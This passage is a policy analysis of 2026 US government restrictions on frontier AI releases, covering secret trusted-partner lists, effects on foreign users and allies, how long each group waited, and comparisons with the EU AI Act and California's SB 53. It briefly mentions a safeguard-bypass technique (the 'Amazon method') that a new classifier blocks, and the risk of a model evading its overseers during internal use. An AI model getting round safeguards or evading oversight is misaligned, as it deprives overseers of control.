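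The August framework may have answered some of these questions for the companies that have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only large companies had seen it and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company can plan its schedule around the requirements, while a newcomer may learn of them only when its model is nearly ready. Customers may face a similar divide. The government says it is withholding the names of trusted partners because they come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that an organisation has little chance of early access unless it already buys from a leading lab.

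The exemption for lower-cost open models spares smaller developers some of this burden, but it is awkward as a security measure because nobody can recall an open model after its release. The exemption may make little difference while American open models remain less capable than frontier models, but it would matter a great deal if one of them caught up.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries most about political abuse. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Because the list of trusted partners is secret, the Democrats might never find out. Officials could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor's through. Conner also fears that they could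 secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of release.

Conner offers no example of officials doing these things. The evidence from June is mixed. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted against it, so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation. But the department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the White House also restricted OpenAI, which had signed the kind of Pentagon contract that Anthropic refused. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. The danger he describes comes from the power to choose in secret, which a later administration would inherit.

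He proposes that Congress pass a law allowing the president to restrict a model temporarily. The president would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress could overrule it. Such a law would have given Anthropic something to appeal against in June, although a court might still have taken longer than 19 days to rule.

### Users and allies abroad

In June, users outside the United States learned that access to an American model could end without notice. A German hospital that had built Fable 5 into its software would have had no vote in the decision, no American court nearby in which to challenge it, and probably no equally good replacement. When some access returned on 26 June, it went to US organisations. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's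 Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing's foreign partners.

Excluding allies can leave Americans less safe too. Companies and volunteers in many countries maintain software that Americans use, so when a European maintainer fixes a flaw, American users benefit as well. An ally that cannot rely on American models also has a reason to use Chinese open weights, because American officials cannot cut off access to them.

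Foreign governments may also lose some ability to check the models. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A request in September would have US agencies test new models before the institute does. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, the public would lose an examiner that is independent of the White House. If US agencies only test first, the loss is smaller, provided that the institute still has enough time to test before release.

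### Who waited, and what the time bought

The June restrictions are a small test of the claim that holding back a model delays public access while powerful actors move first. In the table, day counts start from 12 June for Anthropic's models and from 26 June for GPT-5.6.

| Group | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's American staff | The directive did not stop them | No wait |
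| The developer's foreign staff | 14 days for Mythos 5 | No wait |
| US government testers | Tested old and new safeguards | Tested the model during the preview |
| Selected US organisations | 14 days for Mythos 5 | No wait |
| The public | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
| Partners abroad | More than 18 days for Mythos 5 | About 11 days for the expanded preview |

The order of access fits the claim well. Developers and officials could keep working with the models, selected American organisations came next, and the public and foreign partners waited longest. But the government's delays were short. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a model of the same class, so the company's own choices kept the public waiting more than five times as long as the government did.

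The directive also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models internally for two weeks. Very few government actions in 2026 affected a lab's internal work in this way. However, the directive restricted people by nationality, regardless of whether their work was dangerous.

There is little evidence that keeping Fable 5 unavailable added much protection. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. This is an improvement, but the method had produced only results that weaker models could match, and the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to argue that the old ones were too weak for public use.

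Neither the government nor OpenAI has published any fault that the extra tests of GPT-5.6 found, or any safeguard changed because of them. The tests may have reassured officials who had a legitimate question. A head start for defenders would be a separate benefit, but nobody has disclosed who the 20 or so partners were or what they fixed. On one hacking test, GPT-5.6 did about as well as Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners had already had for 80 days.

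Thirteen days also gives defenders very little time. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, a defender who gets a model 13 days before the public has about an 8% chance of finishing defensive work before the public release and before attackers get their first substitute for the model. With Glasswing's 63 days, the chance is 33%. The government announced its clearinghouse five days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so defenders could not use the clearinghouse during either restriction.

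These restrictions therefore lengthened the public's wait without a visible gain in safety. But they were the government's first attempts, and it could make better use of the same two weeks by choosing the partners in advance, giving them a list of systems to check, and publishing afterwards how many flaws the partners had fixed.

### Rules that begin with release

The European Union and California have written their rules into public law. These rules differ from the American process, and from each other, in what triggers a developer's duties and in whether officials can stop a release.

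| Rule | What sets off the main duties | Can officials stop a release? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model | Not under the order | Only if the developer asks for a review |
| The export control letter of 12 June | A decision about one company | Yes | Only use by foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Yes | Mostly not |
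| California's SB 53 | Making a model available to others | No | Yes, through reporting |

The EU AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, and can fine it for refusing. This power resembles the one Lutnick used, but a published law sets out the grounds for using it, and the company can challenge a decision in court.

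The Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code calls for developers to assess risks while they are still building a model. But a company that never sold its model in Europe and used it only for its own research could probably stay outside the Act altogether.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks. They don't need the state's permission to release the model, and the state cannot block it, so the law delays public access only if a company postpones a release to finish the report.

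California requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. They must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the state can't use them to stop a company from using a model to develop its successor, but they give officials some warning about models that nobody plans to release. The federal order schedules its 30-day review by counting back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the review has no start date for a model that never leaves the lab.

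OpenAI's proposed federal law would override state laws on the same risks. That could end the requirement to report on internal use, unless Congress wrote a similar duty into the federal law.
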